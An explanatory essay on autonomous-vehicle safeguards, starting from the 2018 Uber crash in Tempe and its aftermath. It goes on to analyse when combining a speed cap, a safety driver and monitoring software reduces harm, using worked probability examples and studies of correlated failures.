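A safety driver may react more slowly than someone who is driving. Green's *Death By Uber 3* cites a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers took about 0.9 seconds to respond to a vehicle entering from the side, while people supervising automation took about 2.4. If Vasquez had been watching the road and had reacted 2.4 seconds after the end of the curve, she would barely have had time to stop. If she had first noticed Herzberg two seconds before impact, the car would have hit Herzberg before she braked. An attentive safety driver would therefore have had a much better chance of stopping in time than a distracted one, but Uber could not count on even an attentive driver to do so.

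### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with changes to both safeguards.

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Response to an emergency | One second of suppression, and no hard braking if it could not prevent the collision | Immediate braking, even if it can only soften the impact |
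| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on the driver's attention | Occasional review of recordings | A camera that sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and notifies a supervisor |
| Maximum driving time | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |

Uber solved the conflict with Volvo's system by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to decide which braking command should take priority. The companies, which had described the two systems as incompatible, made them work together within nine months.

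Uber also rewrote the software that had failed first. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing the road anywhere. When Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. The car could have stopped by braking at little more than 2 m/s². Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another pedestrian behaving unusually.

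According to the NTSB, Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the suppression. This suggests either that the original fear was exaggerated or that better software had reduced false alarms. But the cars were driving a short loop at no more than 25 mph, where a mistaken stop is less dangerous, so the result does not show that the old design was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### The dispute over blame

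The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

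Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this ranking astonishing. The same report says that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation and describes how Uber gave one person that job, lap after lap. He thinks her lapse was a predictable result of this arrangement, and that Uber had far more time, knowledge and money to prevent the death than she did. He suspects that the investigators chose her because her failure came last. But the software and Herzberg also failed in the final seconds, and the investigators named neither as the probable cause.

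Green goes too far when he says that looking away had no effect on the outcome, because even late braking would have greatly reduced the impact speed. Watching a television show is also hard to call an unavoidable lapse when most of Uber's drivers, as far as anyone knows, did not do it. His argument about prevention is much stronger. Uber knew that such lapses happened because it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, yet it still relied on one driver for all the hard braking.

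The NTSB's members also saw the crash as more than one person's failure. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the NTSB's report. Its chair called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024). The board does not assign legal fault, but most readers will take "probable cause" to mean blame.

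The courts dealt only with Vasquez. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (2024), and the company settled with Herzberg's family. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

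### The recommendations

The NTSB aimed most of its recommendations at regulators. Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan or apply for approval when it tested in Tempe with a person aboard. The board asked Arizona to require companies to submit applications explaining how they will manage crash risk and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to urge other states to do the same.

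Pennsylvania had already published guidance in July 2018, partly in response to the crash. It asked companies testing above 25 mph to either put a second person in the front or give a single driver enhanced training. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied for permits by the time of the NTSB's report.

The board asked NHTSA to require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to judge whether their safeguards, including the monitoring of safety drivers, were adequate. Only 16 companies had submitted a voluntary assessment by then, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The board also asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system.

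NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* shows that the board closed its recommendation to the state agencies' association in December 2020. It closed the one to Uber in April 2024, after another developer had bought the self-driving group. NHTSA, the federal regulator, still lists both of the recommendations it received as open.

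## When two safeguards do better than one

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of an automated car's errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1), fewer than with a single, stronger safeguard that misses 3%. But an error that one safeguard misses is often hard for the other to catch too. If the backup misses 40% of the errors that reach it, 4% get past both (0.1 × 0.4), and the single safeguard is better. The pair is better only if the backup catches more than 70% of the errors that reach it.

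Testing each safeguard separately cannot tell a company what share of errors gets past both. Each test would show a miss rate of 10%, whether the pair together missed 1% or 4% of errors.

### Layers of protection

In the 1990s, the psychologist James Reason popularised a model that compares layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people at the scene, such as a safety driver looking at a phone. Others are earlier decisions by designers or managers, such as sending out a test car with one person instead of two. The model explains why accidents tend to have several causes, but it gives no way to calculate how often the holes will line up.

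Chemical engineers estimate this with layers of protection analysis, which an American industry body and companies including Dow developed in the 1990s. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes a four-step version.

1. Analysts list the events that could start a particular accident and estimate how often each one happens.
2. For each event, they multiply that frequency by the chance that each protection layer fails when needed.
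3. They add up the results for all the events.
4. They compare the total with a target, and add or improve a layer if the total is too high.

Chambers, who works for the British safety regulator HSE, describes a fuel tank that a depot fills 50 times a year. If staff open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 fillings, a tank could overflow once every four years. A high-level alarm that fails one time in ten reduces this to once every 40 years. But the tank's gauge may also stick at a low reading. The alarm relies on the same gauge, so it offers no protection when this happens.

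The multiplication in step 2 is valid only if the layers are independent. According to the consultancy Primatech, a layer must work regardless of what started the sequence and of any condition that made another layer fail. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) adds that the layer must be able to prevent the accident without help from any other safeguard, and that the company must have documents to prove it. A person acting as a layer must detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. HSE gives no credit for an operator who relies on the control system's sensor or who has other demands on their time.

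HSE applied these rules after the December 2005 explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot where a tank overflowed. Depots had relied on their operators both to control filling and to catch mistakes in it. After the explosion, they added an electromechanical system as a final layer of protection. The investigators had recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*.

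A safety driver would struggle to pass the same tests. The driver is independent of the car's sensors only if they watch the road rather than wait for the software to raise an alert. Having to type notes on a tablet would also take time away from that task. At 45 mph, the driver in the earlier example had about half a second to save a pedestrian who appeared 40 m ahead, so they would need the car to be going slower. Under the strict rules, the driver would not count as a separate layer from the speed cap.

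Giving no credit to a partly dependent safeguard can be too cautious, though. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) considers "almost" independent layers that share only a power supply, a component or a location. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* argues that assuming independence may be too optimistic, while ignoring a partly dependent layer may be too pessimistic. It proposes modeling the dependence explicitly instead, which is also the best way to treat a speed cap and a safety driver.

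### How a speed cap changes the driver's chance of success

A safety driver reduces the share of failures that cause harm, and a speed cap reduces the harm from each failure. In layer of protection analysis, the nearest equivalent to the cap's effect is what the American Institute of Chemical Engineers calls a conditional modifier, such as the chance that a release injures somebody nearby. Analysts multiply by it as they would for any other layer. But a speed cap also changes how well the driver performs, because the driver has more time to react and perhaps less reason to pay attention.

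Adding severity to the formula from Koopman and Osyk allows for both effects:

harm = failure rate × (1 − p) × severity

Here p is the chance of a successful takeover, and severity is the expected number of serious injuries from a failure that nobody corrects. The table gives the harm per failure for an invented case in which severity is 0.3 at 45 mph and 0.05 at 25 mph. This difference is smaller than the difference in the risk of death on either of the earlier injury curves.

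| Safeguards | Severity | p | Harm per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary safety driver at 45 mph | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Excellent safety driver at 45 mph | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.015 |
| 25 mph cap alone | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 25 mph cap, and a driver who uses the extra time | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 25 mph cap, and a bored driver | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The ordinary safety driver would cut harm to a fifth, and the speed cap would cut it to a sixth. If the two effects multiplied, they would leave 0.01. The true figure could be a quarter of that if the lower speed helps the driver, or two and a half times that if it bores them.

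Combining the cap with even a bored driver does better than using the cap or the ordinary driver alone. Only the excellent driver at 45 mph has a lower result, at 0.015. The cap makes severity six times lower, so adding it does harm only if the driver's miss rate rises more than sixfold, here from 5% to over 30%.

It may also be impossible to find a safety driver who is excellent at 45 mph. In the earlier example, an alert driver with a 1.5-second reaction time would still have hit the pedestrian at about 37 mph. A 95% success rate at 45 mph is plausible only if most failures give the driver several seconds to respond.

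The formula treats a takeover as a complete success or a complete failure, which understates the value of combining a speed limit with a safety driver. A driver who brakes late at 25 mph may hit the pedestrian at only 13 mph. But a trip at 25 mph takes 1.8 times as long as the same trip at 45 mph, so the driver has to stay alert for longer. The failure rate may also change, because slower driving gives the software more time to recognise a hazard but encourages other drivers to overtake and cut in.

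### What makes two safeguards fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one condition defeats two safeguards at once. Fog, for example, can hide a pedestrian from both the car's cameras and the safety driver.

Suppose that 10% of a car's errors happen in fog. The automatic emergency braking and the safety driver each miss 4.2% of errors in clear weather and 62% in fog, or 10% overall, and their misses are unrelated within each kind of weather. They then both miss the same error 0.2% of the time in clear weather and 38% of the time in fog, or 4% overall. This matches the 4% in the opening example, and it arises without either safeguard affecting the other.

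Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the general result, which Eckhardt and Lee derived in 1985 for pairs of computer programs that separate teams had written for the same task:

chance that both fail = (average chance of failure)² + variance of difficulty

The difficulty of a situation is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails in it. In the fog example, the square of the average difficulty is 0.01 and the variance is 0.03. The variance is zero only if every situation is equally difficult, so even programs written by teams that never communicate will fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts.

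Two safeguards do better if different situations are difficult for them. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this by replacing the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. A neural network may fail to recognise an overturned lorry that a safety driver would recognise, and an hour of uneventful driving makes the driver less attentive without affecting the network. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, so a company would have to measure it.

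They also describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) puts the average gain from such diversity at a factor of ten to 100. However, some of Knight and Leveson's groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions. Adding a second safeguard is therefore likely to help on average, but a particular pair may not be better than one strong safeguard.

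Fog would weaken a speed cap less than it would weaken a second detector. If the driver sees nothing and p falls to zero, harm in the worked case rises only to 0.05 per failure, the figure for the cap alone, not to 0.3. A company can also address the common cause by lowering the cap or suspending the service in fog. If the cars in the fog example did not drive in fog, only 0.2% of the remaining errors would get past both safeguards.

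#### The temptation to assume independence

Developers have a strong incentive to treat safeguards as independent, because doing so greatly reduces the testing they need. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system and give a simplified example. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor never misses, another misses once and the third misses twice. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

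Suppose that something blinds two of the sensors at the same time in one of every 10,000 encounters. The voting system then fails about ten times as often as the calculation predicts. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters would include no such event, so the data that seem to justify the multiplication would probably not reveal the mistake.

Werling and colleagues account for this problem by including shared causes of failure in their full model. Radar and lidar, for example, can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Ice can defeat a fail-safe design because it can make the steering fail and also lengthen the emergency stop. It would weaken a speed cap in the same way, although a slow car still needs less room to stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns against setting separate safety targets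 for redundant sensors without a thorough analysis of their shared failures.

#### Designers who count on the other safeguard

Each safeguard may be weaker than it looks because its designers expect the other to cover what it misses. Before the Tempe crash, for example, Uber limited its software's braking and relied on the driver to handle emergencies.

It can also be sound for one safeguard to rely on the other, as with a steering limiter in a Level 2 car. The limiter prevents violent swerves, and the driver corrects gentle drifts. According to Werling and colleagues, the lane-keeping software can therefore be fairly ordinary, failing perhaps once every 1,000 hours.

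The division of labour no longer works at Level 3, because the person may be reading when the car begins to drift, so the perception and control software has to meet the strict requirements itself. BMW combined redundant sensors with a restriction to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and neither safeguard depends on a person noticing an error.

#### Complacency and conflicting commands

A safety driver may watch the road less carefully because they know the car is slow or has automatic emergency braking. Unlike with fog, one safeguard then directly weakens the other. This effect is harder to find in tests, since drivers may behave well on a track and relax only after weeks of uneventful work. A company could look for it by presenting the same harmless test events to drivers in cars with and without a speed cap and comparing how often each group misses them.

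Two safeguards can also issue conflicting commands, which is partly why Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking. A safety driver may steer around an obstacle while the software brakes for it, or a limit meant for the software may also restrict the driver's braking. Giving the driver priority solves most of these conflicts, but not when the driver overrides a correct emergency stop, for example by pressing the accelerator in panic.

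### When better software makes its monitor less useful

A pair of safeguards that works well may work badly after a software update. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this in a driving simulator. A neural network that learned from experience drove the car using its own sensors, while a separate monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used lidar to detect obstacles and could trigger emergency braking.

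1. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training.
2. They sent each version on 2,400 simulated trips, in ordinary traffic and with twice as many pedestrians, vehicles or both. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.
3. They replayed the trips with the monitor switched on, and let it brake only in the last two seconds before each crash.
4. They counted the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, which they call its coverage.

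The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth.

| Traffic and version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Ordinary, fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

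With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version of the network crashed 26% less often than the second on its own, but 18% more often with the monitor on. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, so the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. The monitor failed to prevent 25% of the second version's crashes and 40% of the fifth's. The whole car would have been no less safe with the fifth version if that share had risen to no more than 34%.

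An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with the second version and assumed the same coverage for the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all four traffic conditions.

The simulated car crashed every few kilometres even with the monitor on, and in this set-up the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is in real cars. The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the network, so the experiment gives no reason to leave a monitor out. The result is a strong reason to retest the complete system after each significant update, although this costs much more than testing only the changed part.

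A safety driver is also a monitor, and can lose value in the same way. Koopman and Osyk worry that people pay less attention as failures become rare. The simulated monitor did not have this problem, but its coverage still fell because the mix of failures had changed. A safety driver could suffer from both effects. A speed cap does not depend on attention, but it can still lose value if the failures that remain after an update are ones in which speed matters little, such as continuing to drive with someone trapped under the vehicle.

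### When one strong measure is better

One strong safeguard is better than two weaker ones if the errors that get past one of the weaker ones usually get past the other too, as the opening arithmetic shows. Adding a safeguard can also weaken an existing one by more than it contributes, as in the worked case. A company whose budget covers either two moderately reliable safeguards or one very reliable one has to compare the protection each option would provide.

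A safeguard can also cause harm, and that harm does not shrink as the software improves. Suppose the ordinary driver in the worked case still succeeds 80% of the time at 25 mph. The cap then reduces harm per failure by 0.05, from 0.06 to 0.01. If the software fails once every 100,000 miles, the cap prevents one serious injury every 2 million miles. It does more harm than good if the slow car causes serious injuries more often than that by obstructing traffic. If failures become ten times rarer, the cap is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one serious injury every 20 million miles.

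These conditions lead to different choices for different vehicles.

If a campus shuttle hits a pedestrian at 10 mph, the pedestrian's risk of death is about 1% or less on both of the earlier injury curves. Suppose each uncorrected failure causes an average of 0.005 injuries and an attendant catches half of the failures. The attendant then prevents 0.0025 injuries per failure, a tenth of what the bored driver prevents in the capped car in the worked case. If a needless emergency stop injures a standing passenger once in 1,000 times, an attendant who makes three such stops for every real failure does more harm than good. The low cap is therefore the better single measure, together with seat belts and a rule that the shuttle stays still after a collision. An attendant may still be worth having to help passengers, but the operator should not rely on one to prevent collisions.

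For an urban test car, combining a 25 mph cap with a safety driver is clearly better than using either alone. The software is immature, pedestrians may appear with little warning, and other traffic is slow enough that the cap causes few problems. The cap gives the driver time to act and limits the damage when they don't, while the driver can deal with failures that no engineer foresaw. The main danger is that the driver relaxes, so the company has to keep checking that drivers succeed in well over 70% of takeovers.

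On a motorway, capping a truck's speed low enough to make a collision survivable would itself be dangerous. If a 40-tonne truck hits a stationary 2-tonne car at 35 mph, the car is suddenly moving at about 33 mph, which could still kill the people inside. With the truck capped at 35 mph, traffic travelling at 70 mph would also be closing on it from behind at 35 mph.

The driver has more time on a motorway than in a city, at least for an obstacle in plain view. A truck travelling at 56 mph and braking at 5 m/s² needs about 63 m to stop, so a driver who sees a stopped vehicle 200 m ahead has 5.5 seconds to act. A steering fault leaves far less time. A truck 2.5 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has half a metre on each side. If the fault accelerates it sideways at 3 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the truck moves 3.4 m and ends up entirely in the next lane. If sideways acceleration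 is limited to 1 m/s² beyond what any bend in the road requires, the truck moves 1.1 m in the same time and ends up about 0.6 m over the line.

For the truck, the useful combination is a steering limit and a driver, with the speed close to that of other trucks. If the company wants to remove the driver, it needs a backup system that can steer and brake the truck to a safe place after the main system fails, because it cannot rely on a low speed cap as the shuttle operator can.

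### Which safeguard to relax first

A company that starts with both a speed cap and a safety driver can either raise the cap or remove the driver first. In the worked case, removing the driver leaves 0.05 injuries per failure. Raising the cap to 45 mph and keeping the driver leaves 0.3 × (1 − p), which is lower only if the driver succeeds in more than 83% of takeovers at the higher speed. The ordinary driver succeeds in 80%, slightly too few. If drivers become less attentive as failures become rarer, the case for removing the driver first is stronger.

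The opposite order has practical advantages. A safety driver's takeovers show engineers where the software goes wrong, and that information is most valuable at speeds the car has not driven before. A speed cap is also easier to restore than a safety driver. Waymo restricted freeway driving across its fleet one day after its cars drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Recruiting and training drivers for thousands of cars would take months.

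The company can get most of both advantages by treating each speed range separately. It first tests at up to 25 mph with a driver, then removes the driver at those speeds once the evidence is good enough. Other cars then test at up to 35 mph with drivers aboard, while the driverless cars stay at or below 25 mph. Drivers therefore supervise the software at speeds that are new to it, and not for thousands of hours of driving that it already handles well. This plan requires cars with a steering wheel and pedals. The company must also change only one safeguard at a time, so that it knows which change to suspect if crashes increase.

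When a company removes the safety driver, it should also remove the limits on steering, since their main purpose is to give the driver time to respond. It should therefore first prove that its software can steer safely without human correction. A limit on routine braking can stay, because it protects the people in the car behind.

### The data that would justify relaxing a safeguard

Total mileage and the number of takeovers are too coarse to support any of these decisions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows the software's planned action or intervenes. If a log records only "four failures in 50,000 decisions", an assessor can't tell whether the monitor braked needlessly four times or missed four hazards. They find that even assessors who try to use such data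 cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Salako and Muhammad recommend recording each decision with the software version, the conditions and the speed range, for example a dry city street by day at 10 to 15 m/s (22 to 34 mph). Deciding whether an intervention was necessary usually requires a counterfactual simulation, since a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. They acknowledge that such simulations can be wrong, and their method does not account for that uncertainty.

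To compare a pair of safeguards with one strong measure, a company also needs to know how often both miss the same error. It could stage errors on a test track, identify the ones that drivers miss, and check whether the emergency braking catches them. Suppose drivers miss 10% of 1,000 staged errors, leaving 100 for the emergency braking. The braking would have to catch about 79 of those 100 for the company to conclude with 95% confidence that it catches more than 70% of such errors. If the company staged only 100 errors, drivers would miss about ten, and the braking would have to catch all ten to support the same conclusion.

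The hardest thing to show is that a safeguard is no longer needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that demonstrating a very low failure rate may take more failure-free driving than is feasible. Companies therefore also rely on design reviews and simulation, either of which may be wrong.

Strigini (2025) shows how much that doubt matters with an example from aviation. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but 10% have one every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000 of an accident on each flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certification was wrong.

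Safe operation reduces this doubt quickly if a bad design would have frequent accidents. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the chance that the model is a bad one falls from 10% to about five in a million, and the risk of an accident falls to about one in 7 million per flight. But if the bad models had an accident only once in 100,000 flights, 1,000 safe flights would hardly change the estimate. A short trial without a driver can therefore reveal a terrible system, but not one moderately worse than a human driver.

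*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding in stages for this reason. The operator starts at a scale where the risk is acceptable even if its safety claim may be wrong, then uses the record of safe operation to justify each extension. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and his colleagues consider some form of this practice inevitable, because any such claim has a real chance of being wrong. For an automated fleet, the scale could be the number of driverless cars at a given speed. Ten cars at 35 mph expose the public to far less risk than 1,000 would, but they take 100 times as long to accumulate the same mileage.
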